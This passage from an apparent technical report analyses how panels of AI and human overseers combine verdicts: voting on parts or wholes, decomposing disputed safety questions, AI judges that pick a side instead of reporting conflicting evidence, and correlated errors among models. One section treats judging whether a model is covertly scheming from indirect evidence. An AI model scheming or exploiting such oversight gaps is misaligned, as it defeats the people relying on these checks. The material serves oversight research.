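List and Pettit proved that no voting rule avoids such conflicts altogether. They looked for a rule that

- works for any combination of answers, as long as each overseer's own answers are consistent
- gives every overseer an equal say
- treats every question alike, so that a two-to-one vote counts the same on a part as on the whole
- always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

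No rule does all four. Voting on the parts means ignoring the panel's votes on the whole, while voting only on the whole leaves the panel with no shared answer on the parts, so a developer whose change fails may not learn what to fix.

Requiring agreement on every part leaves some questions undecided, but the agreement doesn't always have to be unanimous. With k connected questions, the answers can't contradict each other if each has the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the overseers. The example has three questions (two parts and the whole), so the threshold is more than two-thirds, which means three out of three overseers, or at least seven out of ten. If more than two-thirds accept each part, fewer than a third reject each one, so fewer than two-thirds can reject the whole, which is below the threshold.

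The panel can also report that its votes conflict and leave the decision to someone else. List and Pettit describe an authority who decides only in such cases and whose decisions members can appeal.

The combining rule matters for scores too. If three judges give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the median is 0.8 and the average is 0.6. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI models in legal consultations, uses the median of three judges' scores. In the two categories that depend most on professional judgement, switching to the average would change more than half the scores by more than 0.05.

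### Which vote is right more often

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compared voting on the parts with voting on the whole. In their model, each overseer judges each part correctly with probability p, and all judgements are independent. Each part is sound with probability q, and the whole is sound only if both parts are.

Take three overseers with p = 0.8. The majority is right about a single part with probability

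3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2 + 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.896.

Voting on the parts approves a safe change 80% of the time (0.896<sup>2</sup>), because both majorities must be right. A single overseer approves a safe change 64% of the time (0.8<sup>2</sup>), so a majority vote on the whole approves it 70% of the time. But if one part is faulty, voting on the parts wrongly approves the change 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the whole.

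The overall winner depends on how reliable the overseers are. These figures follow from Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas when half of all parts are sound (q = 0.5).

| Each overseer is right about a part | Vote on the whole | Vote on the parts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 73.4% correct | 71.0% correct |
| 80% of the time | 89.1% correct | 90.1% correct |

Voting on the change as a whole does better when overseers are few and unreliable and most changes are unsafe, because it benefits more from lucky mistakes. An overseer who misses a data leak but wrongly objects to the input handling still correctly votes "unsafe". This advantage isn't worth much at 60%, though. When q is 0.5, three-quarters of the changes are unsafe, so rejecting everything would be right 75% of the time and beat both rules.

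If the panel also has to be right about each part, voting on the parts is always at least as good. With p = 0.8, voting on the parts gets both right 80% of the time, while a majority of overseers gets both parts right 70% of the time. Being right about each part matters when someone has to repair the change, or when a developer trains a model on the overseers' reasons.

Voting on the whole can become much worse as a panel grows. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives the example of people who are each right about each part 65% of the time. When both parts are sound, each person recognises this only 42% of the time (0.65<sup>2</sup>), so a majority vote on the whole becomes more likely to reject something sound as more people vote.

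List also describes the opposite case, in which people can tell that something is wrong but not where. Members of a space agency's board may all sense that a shuttle is unsafe but suspect different components. Suppose nine engineers review a change to five files, one of which has a serious bug. Each has a 60% chance of noticing that something is wrong, but only a 30% chance of blaming the right file. If they vote on the whole change, a majority rejects it 73% of the time, but if they vote on each file, a majority rejects one of them only about 10% of the time. List advises voting at the level where the overseers are reliable.

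Voting on the parts also gives overseers a reason to answer tactically. In the opening example, overseer 2 could block the change by answering "no" to both questions, despite believing that the change handles inputs correctly. List notes that if everyone who cares only about the outcome answers tactically, voting on the parts gives the same result as voting on the whole. An organisation can make tactical answering harder by giving each part to different overseers.

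### When a false "safe" costs more than a false alarm

A company choosing a rule also has to consider which mistake costs more. In the earlier example of the payment service, deploying a serious bug cost $200,000, rejecting a good change cost $20,000 and a thorough check cost $2,000. The table applies those costs to 1,000 changes, 250 of them safe, with three overseers who are each right about a part 80% of the time. It assumes that a thorough check is always right and leaves out the cost of the panel.

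| Rule | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected | Checks | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each part | 49 | 49 | 0 | $10,800 |
| Majority vote on the whole | 35 | 74 | 0 | $8,600 |
| Approve only if all three accept every part | 2 | 184 | 0 | $4,100 |
| Check if the two majority votes conflict | 35 | 49 | 38 | $8,200 |
| Check every split verdict on the whole | 2 | 12 | 403 | $1,500 |

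Of the three rules without checks, voting on the parts is best if a false "safe" is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Voting on the whole is best between about 1.8 and 3.3 times, and requiring agreement on every part is best above that. At the payment company's ratio of ten to one, requiring agreement on every part is clearly best. But it also rejects nearly three-quarters of the safe changes, which developers may not tolerate for long.

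Checking only when the two majority votes conflict helps little, because most wrongly approved changes win both votes. Checking every split verdict is by far the cheapest rule. A check brings in new evidence, while the voting rules only combine opinions the panel already has. This result depends on overseers making independent mistakes, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that AI judges' mistakes are highly correlated.

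For larger panels, a false "safe" has to do much more harm before a majority vote on the whole change is better than majority votes on its parts. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, calculated this for panels of eleven, assuming safe changes and changes with one fault are equally common. If each overseer is right about a part 60% of the time, voting on the whole change is better once a false "safe" does about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. That threshold rises to about 11 times at 75% accuracy and about 64 times at 90%. A company with a large, competent panel can therefore usually vote on the parts, unless its overseers are like the engineers who sense a bug but can't find it.

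When overseers search for errors instead of answering fixed questions, a majority rule can miss many of them. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of AI models looked for errors in written reasoning. On all four mixed panels, counting only the errors that a majority flagged gave the lowest share of false alarms, but it found only 38% to 63% of the errors. On the panel of the strongest models, counting everything that any model flagged found 88%. If missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, a single specific objection should be enough to prompt a check.

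### Judges that won't report a conflict

Letting overseers report a conflict works only if they do so. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked AI judges to compare claims with evidence and answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". A public dataset labelled 150 of the claims as conflicting. A panel of three judges still answered "supported" or "refuted" on 28 of them (18.7%), and four newer models, tested one at a time, did so on 21% to 48%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but not for patients with lung disease who wear an N-95 mask for a long time. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

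These rates come from prompts that explained the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it. When Xu only listed the four labels, the newer models picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. When Xu asked separately, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. An organisation should therefore ask separately whether there is serious evidence on both sides before it asks for a verdict.

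Making the judges break each claim down first was less effective. It reduced the problem for three of the four newer models but corrected only about half of the verdicts that had wrongly picked a side. The strongest judge improved mostly by also calling one-sided evidence conflicting. Nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. A majority vote can make the problem worse by overruling a lone judge who reports a conflict.

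### Parts that remain matters of judgement

So far, each part has had a correct answer that a competent overseer would probably find. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this is often not true for the questions that matter most in AI safety. Their main example is whether a new AI model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't safely deploy the model to find out, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

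One piece of evidence about whether a new model is safe might be an experiment on a smaller model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Two experts can agree on every result and still disagree about how much it reveals about the new model. Splitting the safety question produces the sub-question "how relevant is this experiment?", which still takes judgement to answer. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current proposals for debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling assume that one person can answer each sub-question clearly and correctly.

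Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition helps even if it only moves the hard judgement to a lower level, as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They leave open how often this is true of alignment research. The gain in reliability must also outweigh the errors that build up when many sub-answers must all be right.

An organisation could test this on completed research whose outcome is known. It could ask some reviewers for a verdict on the whole and others for answers to the parts, then compare the two groups' accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar method for testing oversight in general, using tasks that are hard for non-experts but that experts can mark.

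### Ten papers with one assumption

Good sub-answers can still produce a bad verdict if whoever combines them treats related findings as independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. Together the papers seem to make scheming very unlikely, but they might all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

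Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers were independent, ten of them would reduce the odds to 1 in 1,024, or a chance of about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after reading all ten, reviewers still see a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way and the chance remains 50%. The overall chance of scheming is then

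0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%,

which is about a hundred times higher. Another ten papers based on the same theory could hardly lower it, since almost all the remaining risk comes from the theory. The most useful next sub-question is whether the theory is right.

Shared assumptions that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with. Bowkis and colleagues give three sources: AI agents with the same training, human reviewers with the same biases, and studies that use the same methods. Comparing the findings two at a time may not be enough, because a group of findings can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. Selecting a few key papers makes the findings easier to combine, but the verdict then depends on the judgement of whoever selects them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from engineers who write safety cases for complex systems. Some of these engineers draw a network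 of which findings depend on which assumptions and attach probabilities to the links.

Overlooking a shared assumption can make a verdict either overconfident or underconfident. The ten papers all support the same conclusion, so a flaw common to all of them removes support that seemed independent. In the code change, both parts must hold. If each is 95% likely to hold and the two are independent, the change is safe with a probability of about 90%. If both findings rely on the same test system and are wrong only when that system is faulty, the probability is 95%. Whoever combines the answers therefore needs to know whether they are alternative reasons for a conclusion or separate requirements.

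### When to stop splitting

If the panel disagrees on a sub-question, that sub-question goes through the same process again, which could continue indefinitely. Before splitting it further, the organisation should check whether its answer can still change the verdict. For example, if everyone agrees that a code change leaks data, the change is unsafe regardless of how the dispute about inputs is resolved.

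If the answer does matter, the next step depends on whether evidence is missing. Xu distinguishes insufficient evidence, which a further search might remedy, from conflicting evidence, which still conflicts after the judge has seen everything relevant. A missing fact calls for a search or a test. When nothing is missing, splitting the question again makes sense only if the new parts are easier to judge. For example, "How relevant is this experiment?" might become "Does the new model behave like the smaller one on these tasks?", which researchers can measure. Replacing it with "How similar are the two models?" would only restate the disagreement.

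The organisation should also decide, before it sees the votes, how far to split the question. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that voting on the parts can give different verdicts at different depths. In the payment example, customers are safe from double charges if either the new code never resends a charge or the provider ignores repeats. Suppose one overseer trusts only the code, another trusts only the provider, and the third trusts neither. The panel votes two to one that customers won't pay twice. If the company instead asks about each safeguard separately, the panel votes two to one against both, and the verdict is reversed. Someone who could choose the depth after seeing the votes could therefore choose the verdict. In this case, testing each safeguard is better than either vote.

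Further splitting should stop when

- the disputed part can no longer change the verdict
- the next split would cost more than the mistakes it is likely to prevent
- nobody can suggest a test, a fact or a sub-question that is easier to judge
- the overseers agree on the facts and differ only in the risks they would accept.

If overseers still disagree on a sub-question, the organisation should record the disagreement instead of forcing an answer. The record should include the disputed sub-question, the votes and reasons on each side, any assumption that several answers share, and the verdict that would follow from each possible answer. If the organisation must act anyway, the record should also name the person or policy that made the decision, so that nobody later mistakes it for agreement among the overseers.

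## Whether decomposition resolves disagreement or hides it

Once a company has split a disputed question into parts, its overseers may well agree on the answer to each part. They may have found out who was right, or the parts may leave out the point they disagreed on.

Decomposition resolves a disagreement among overseers when it raises both their agreement and their accuracy, and hides it when only agreement rises. It also hides a disagreement when it moves the disputed matter to a part of the process the overseers no longer vote on: the choice of sub-questions, the weights that combine the answers, or a pooled label (a single rating that replaces several people's ratings).

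Suppose two reviewers of the payment service both give a change 4 out of 5 for security and 2 out of 5 for reliability. One thinks security should count for 80% of the verdict, which makes the total 3.6. The other would give reliability 80%, which makes it 2.4. The pass mark is 3, so only the first reviewer would pass the change. The company then asks each reviewer only for the two scores and averages them. Both totals are now 3, so the change passes and the reviewers appear to agree. They still disagree about how much security matters, but their verdicts no longer show it because the form's designer chose the weights.

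That can be a proper way to settle a dispute about values, if the person responsible for the policy chose the weights knowingly. A dispute about facts needs a standard of accuracy that doesn't come from the overseers, such as a test or a later outcome. Most of the studies below use human ratings as the standard, so they show only whether AI judges' ratings moved closer to people's.

### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

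The closest published test of repairs guided by disagreement is *Agreement Without Alignment*, from October 2026. Its researchers fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before they collected any results. They used three sets of material that people had already rated: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chatbot dialogue (USR). The procedure had five steps:

1. An editor model split the rating guidelines for SummEval and USR into 41 criteria. HealthBench already had 34, which made 75.
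2. On a fifth of the material, five AI judges marked each criterion as pass, fail or not applicable, and gave a reason.
3. The researchers calculated how often pairs of judges differed on each criterion.
4. The editor rewrote the most disputed criteria, 23 in all, after reading the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. It never saw the human ratings.
5. The judges scored the rest of the material with the old rubric and with the new one.

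Almost any edit that adds examples or context might raise agreement, so as a control, the editor also followed the same instructions to rewrite 23 criteria it had left alone the first time. The table shows what the targeted edits changed. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges. A rank correlation measures agreement with people for SummEval and USR, and macro-F1 measures it for HealthBench.

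| Material | Agreement between judges, against the old rubric | Agreement between judges, against the control | Agreement with people, against the old rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The researchers had decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. The changes on SummEval met this standard in both comparisons, so the choice of criteria mattered there. The judges did not move detectably closer to the human experts, although the interval is consistent with a small gain (up to 0.021) or a slightly larger loss. No change on HealthBench or USR met the standard, and the fall in agreement with people on HealthBench was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The edited criteria applied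 to only 15% of HealthBench cases, which would have diluted any effect.

The editor could see that the judges read a criterion in different ways, but not which reading the human experts had used. Suppose some judges think a "complete" summary must cover the main points, and others also expect names and dates. Rewording the criterion to require names and dates would make the judges agree. But if the experts had looked only for the main points, more judges would then be applying a different standard from the experts.

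The control points in the same direction. Rewriting undisputed criteria barely changed agreement among the judges, but it left them slightly closer to people on all three sets than the targeted edits did. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one on SummEval came very close. The judges agreed with one another more on SummEval under the new rubric, but the two largest contradicted themselves more often on repeated items than they had under the old one.

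The study also tested splitting the original rubric into a list of separate criteria without rewriting it. When judges used this list, alpha fell from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench, and barely changed on USR. Only the drop on SummEval was clearly larger than chance would explain. The judges still had to turn the list into one overall score, and a longer list may have given them more ways to differ.

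That is also the main reason not to treat the study as a test of the whole loop. No judge answered the criteria one at a time for someone else to combine, and the editor rewrote each criterion only once. The editor and three of the five judges were also Claude models, which may read a new wording the same way. The researchers recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean. In the payment example, the company can use the split verdict to find out that "safe" is ambiguous, but it shouldn't let an AI editor pick the meaning.

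### Asking about each criterion separately

Judges seem to answer small questions better when asked one at a time. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with human raters. In one task, the models and the people judged how well 250 AI responses followed instructions. People rated each response as a whole, from one to five, and also answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. The table shows how closely the models' ratings agreed with human ratings of the same kind, whether overall or yes-or-no. Agreement is measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

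| What the model answered | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| All the yes-or-no questions in one call | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Each yes-or-no question in its own call | 0.46 | 0.45 |

When the models received all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes", possibly because an early answer influenced later ones. Asking each question in a separate call mostly fixed this, but agreement was still no higher than for a single overall rating. This may be because the researchers scored the list by the share of "yes" answers, which gives a trivial instruction the same weight as an essential one.

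The models also marked student essays on qualities such as organisation and word choice. For Llama, separate calls were significantly better than a joint call on 11 of 13 criteria and never significantly worse. For GPT-4o, they were better on six and worse on four. Adding context and three marked essays as examples raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria but lowered Llama's on three. An organisation can therefore expect separate calls to help on average, but should still check its own judges.

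Another approach is to keep only the criteria that judges can apply consistently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by

(1 + number of unanimous verdicts) / (2 + number of verdicts).

If three judges apply a criterion to 20 answers and are unanimous on 18, the score is 19/22, or 0.86. If they are unanimous on 14, it is 0.68. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter keeps the criterion in the first case and drops it in the second. The method needs at least three judges, since with two the score gives no more information than their ordinary rate of agreement.

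On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, this filter raised the judges' chance-corrected agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The judges also became more consistent with each other, but both gains apply only to the criteria the filter kept. On two sets of financial reports, it removed more than half of the criteria. A company that filtered its code-review questions this way might lose "Could a customer pay twice?" because the reviewers can't agree on it. The remaining verdicts would be more accurate, but they would no longer cover double payments. It would be safer to use the same score to choose which criteria to send to an expert, starting with the low-scoring ones.

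On the legal tasks, a criterion's consistency score was also a weak guide to how well the judges matched people on it, with a correlation of 0.13. The AI judges gave a positive verdict 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the lawyers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering doesn't fully remove this leniency.

### Splitting claims for fact-checking

The largest body of evidence on splitting comes from fact-checking, where many automatic systems break a text into small claims and check each one. The results conflict. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to find out why by combining three ways of splitting with several checkers. VeriScore keeps only claims that a search could confirm, FactScore cuts a text into the smallest facts it can, and Wice falls in between. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported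 texts, so guessing scores 50%.

| Material and checker | No split | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. The table loosely fits this, since MiniCheck lost accuracy on the short Wikipedia claims, which it already handled well, and gained a little on the longer answers, where its accuracy had been close to chance. Their explanation is that smaller claims are easier to check, but each extra claim adds another chance of a bad search or a bad split.

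One experiment joined between one and nine sentences into a text and split it into a fixed number of claims. F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses, was 0.94 for a single sentence left whole and 0.85 for one split into nine claims. For nine sentences, F1 rose from 0.62 without a split to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The number of claims that gave the highest F1 was never larger than the number of sentences.

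The researchers also read through cases in which splitting had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and found four kinds of mistake:

- The split leaves out context, such as a cause or a contrast.
- A sub-claim is vague because it has lost the name it referred to.
- The split cuts a simple fact into repetitive fragments.
- A sub-claim changes the original meaning.

One text about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, mentions delays and budget problems, and ends with what the aircraft's success will depend on. VeriScore dropped that ending, so a panel could agree on every claim in its list and never consider the sentence that was open to dispute. FactScore produced the sub-claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what it is a factor in. Asking a model to look for the four mistakes and repair the split raised accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from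 57.9% to 67.0% with FactScore and GPT-4o-mini, slightly above the result without splitting.

Evidence matters as much as wording. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, and people marked the passages relevant to each. The model Qwen3-14B then judged each rumour as a whole, with a macro-F1 of 56.4% when the rumours were not split.

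| What the model received | Evidence matched to each sub-claim | All the evidence repeated for every sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the sub-claims | 62.7% | 58.7% |
| No answers to the sub-claims | 54.9% | 58.1% |

Only the top-left combination was a clear improvement, and its score is an upper limit because people supplied the sub-answers. When the model used predicted sub-answers, it scored about 60% with matched evidence and 43% with repeated evidence. On MMM-Fact, a larger and more varied collection, splitting with repeated evidence and no sub-answers lowered the score from 75.5% to 68.8%. The company should therefore attach the relevant code or test result to each sub-question, because giving every reviewer the full file each time may do more harm than good.

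*MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. It advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers often work best on claims of a different size from those a standard splitting method produces. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a study of claims about numbers, splitting helped most on claims labelled "conflicting". This is the most encouraging result for the loop, since partly true claims are likely to divide a panel. *QuanTemp* attributes the gain mainly to better searches, which suggests that the sub-questions helped by bringing in new evidence.

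These studies measured accuracy, not whether several checkers agreed more after a question was split. They can show that splitting sometimes produces worse answers, but not how often a panel would have agreed unanimously on those answers.

### Whole and itemised ratings by people

People can also lose information when they judge by parts. The best recent evidence comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compiled the legal dataset used in the filtering experiment. Its 30 tasks, which included drafting arguments against a court brief and listing the risks in a contract, came from a private collection written by former attorneys at large law firms. For each task, an AI model wrote answers under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one practising lawyers then either chose the better of two whole answers or scored each answer against a detailed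 rubric written by legal experts.

| | Comparing whole answers | Itemised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the better answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after combining the lawyers' judgements | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap looks larger in the second row because combining many judgements cancels out individual mistakes. A modest but steady preference for the better answer then produces an almost perfect ranking, while a very slight preference remains mostly noise.

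The lawyers' total scores on the rubric varied widely, but when Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Lawyers could therefore agree on whether an answer cited the right clause without learning which answer gave better advice. The gain from filtering was measured against the lawyers' verdicts on these criteria, so AI judges that match those verdicts better haven't necessarily become better at recognising good legal work.

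The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition. One group of judgements compared whole answers, while the other scored each answer alone, item by item. People may find it easier to choose between two answers than to score one. A better rubric might also have done better.

Length explains part of the result too. The researchers rewrote some of the weaker answers to be longer than the stronger ones, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share of the advantage lowers the 66.9% to roughly 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. This correction probably also removes some real differences in quality, since careful legal work covers more exceptions and so runs longer.

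Reliability is harder to compare because there is no agreement figure for the rubric. When choosing between whole answers, a lawyer agreed with the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, so they often disagreed even with the more accurate method. Reviewing earlier research, Yang and colleagues note that itemised scoring and comparison can both produce high agreement between raters, but that neither guarantees the raters are judging quality. Raters who use a rubric are also prone to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for individual criteria, so five part scores may reflect a single opinion.

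The data that Huynh and colleagues used allow a more direct comparison, because the same experts judged the AI responses both as wholes and through yes-or-no questions. The tau between their two sets of ratings was only about 0.54. On essays, where different people gave the two kinds of rating, tau was between 0.59 and 0.68. GPT-4o's overall ratings of the essays matched its ratings of their parts more closely, with a tau of 0.76 to 0.84. That could mean the model applies its standards more consistently than people do, or that it has a stronger halo effect.

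A rating built from parts and a rating of the whole are not interchangeable, even when the same person gives both. An organisation may still want both, because a developer can use the part ratings to see what to repair.

### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Disagreement can also disappear from the standard used to measure accuracy. Researchers often treat the median of several people's ratings as the correct answer. Suppose three people rate a code summary 1, 3 and 5, and an AI judge gives it 3. The judge matches the median exactly, while the people differ from one another by 2.7 points on average. This makes the judge look better than any pair of people, though nobody has shown that 3 is right.

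*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in software engineering. In one of its datasets, six people had rated how well 400 descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change. Their ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for half of the descriptions. On that half, GPT-4 agreed with the pooled label at an alpha of 0.63, while the people agreed with one another at 0.40.

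That comparison is unfair to the people, because a median is steadier than any one person's rating and therefore easier to match. He and colleagues also compared each person with the median of the other five. The human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. Over all 400 descriptions, the people were slightly ahead, at 0.78 against 0.75. GPT-4 still had a small lead when compared directly with individual raters on the contested descriptions, so it may have been about as good as a person there, but not far better.

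Even with a fairer baseline, the way summaries are selected can bias the comparison. The researchers also looked at code summaries to which three people had each given a different score for content. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.41 to 0.45, while the people's agreement was about zero. But selecting summaries on which these people disagreed guarantees that their agreement will be low, and the model's scores played no part in the selection. As a check, the researchers treated one person as the judge and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person then led the others by 0.39 to 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 to 0.30.

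Because the loop selects questions that split the panel, a company could easily misread its results. A new judge who rules after a split verdict will look more reliable than the panel, even with the same ability. If some of the original verdicts were careless slips, the panel's agreement will also rise when the company simply asks the same questions again. To credit the sub-questions, the company has to show that they improved the results more than asking again did.

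Over whole datasets, every judge that the original studies recommended scored below the matched human baseline, although the gap was not significant for code readability. Three newer models and two systems that combined several AI agents brought no consistent improvement. The summary score that He and colleagues propose gives more weight to items on which people agree. The contested descriptions made up 50% of the items but received 17% of the weight. This weighting makes sense for ranking judges in general, but the score would be a poor measure of a system meant to handle disputes.

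### Records that expose hidden disagreement

A final verdict and an agreement rate are not enough to tell whether breaking down a question resolved any disagreement. The organisation also has to keep the information that the process would otherwise discard.

| Where the disagreement can go | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of sub-questions | Who wrote them, and whether each overseer accepted beforehand that they cover the original question | An overseer accepts every sub-answer but rejects the verdict |
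| New wording | The old and new versions, and who chose the new meaning | Agreement rises, but accuracy on known cases does not |
| Dropped questions | Every question removed, with the reason | The questions that divided the panel are the ones that disappeared |
| The weights | The combining rule, fixed before anyone answers, and each overseer's preferred weights | The verdict depends on whose weights the organisation uses |
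| A pooled label | Every individual answer | The label lies between two groups and matches neither |

The most useful addition is probably a second overall verdict, in which each overseer answers the original question again after the sub-questions, privately and before seeing the combined result. A reviewer who accepts every sub-answer but still worries about card numbers in the log can then answer "unsafe". Without the second verdict, the company would record unanimous agreement on the sub-answers and miss the objection.

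He and colleagues recommend publishing individual ratings, reporting results separately for items on which people agree and disagree, and keeping human review for the contested ones. An organisation can apply the same advice to its own panel by reporting accuracy separately for split and unanimous verdicts.

It also needs a comparison group. Suppose the company has 200 old code changes on which two reviewers disagreed, and later events have shown which changes were safe. The company decomposes a random half and simply asks the reviewers again about the other half. These invented results show a possible outcome.

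| | Reviewers now agree | Final verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | 30% | 55% |
| Decomposed, disagreement hidden | 80% | 57% |
| Decomposed, disagreement resolved | 80% | 80% |

With 100 changes in each half, a difference in accuracy of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. The company would notice a large improvement like the one in the last row, but would need several times as many cases to detect a small one.

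## Errors on which all the overseers agree

Reviewers sometimes agree on a wrong answer. A company that breaks down only the questions on which its reviewers disagree will never catch these errors, however well it handles the questions it does break down. Testing decomposition on past disagreements won't reveal them either, because those tests leave out the questions on which the reviewers agreed.

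### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used hundreds of models' answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
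|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Mostly ten options | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Asking overseers for a specific answer instead of a yes or no reveals fewer joint errors than one would hope, because models tend to choose the same wrong option. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

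More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha, but the expected disagreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% and give the same wrong answer on about 1%, so they would disagree on about 35%. If they actually disagree on only 20%, the score is about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

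Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The scores rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. If this continues, better overseers will make fewer mistakes, but a disagreement trigger will miss a larger share of them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* comes closest to measuring these errors for a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 of the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, and the majority label of 100 people counted as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Because there were three possible labels, the judges could all be wrong and still disagree with each other, as they did on 22 of the 51 pairs. They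 all gave the same wrong label on the other 29.

Of the 319 unanimous verdicts, 29 (9.1%) were wrong. Escalating every split verdict would have caught the panel's other 251 or so errors, about 90% of the total, but it would have meant sending 681 of the 1,000 pairs for further work. An organisation that can't escalate that many would have to accept some split verdicts, and therefore more errors.

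The study expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. No number of similar judges could raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The result was almost the same when the researcher reworded the prompt, and slightly worse (1.9) when the judges reasoned step by step before answering. Unclear sentences don't explain it either, because on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

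Shared errors are rarer on some tasks. Liu counted how often all four models in a panel gave the same wrong answer. They never did so on the 60 AIME problems, and they did so on 0.4% of MATH-500, 3% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figure looks small only because the panel was rarely unanimous there. Liu estimates the share as

s<sup>M</sup> × (probability that all M models are wrong),

where s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on 20% of questions and s is 0.7, they agree on a wrong answer on about 5% of questions. On yes-or-no questions s is always 1, so the figure would be the full 20%. Models can give many different wrong answers to a mathematics problem, which may be why they so rarely agreed on one.

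### Whether a more varied panel helps

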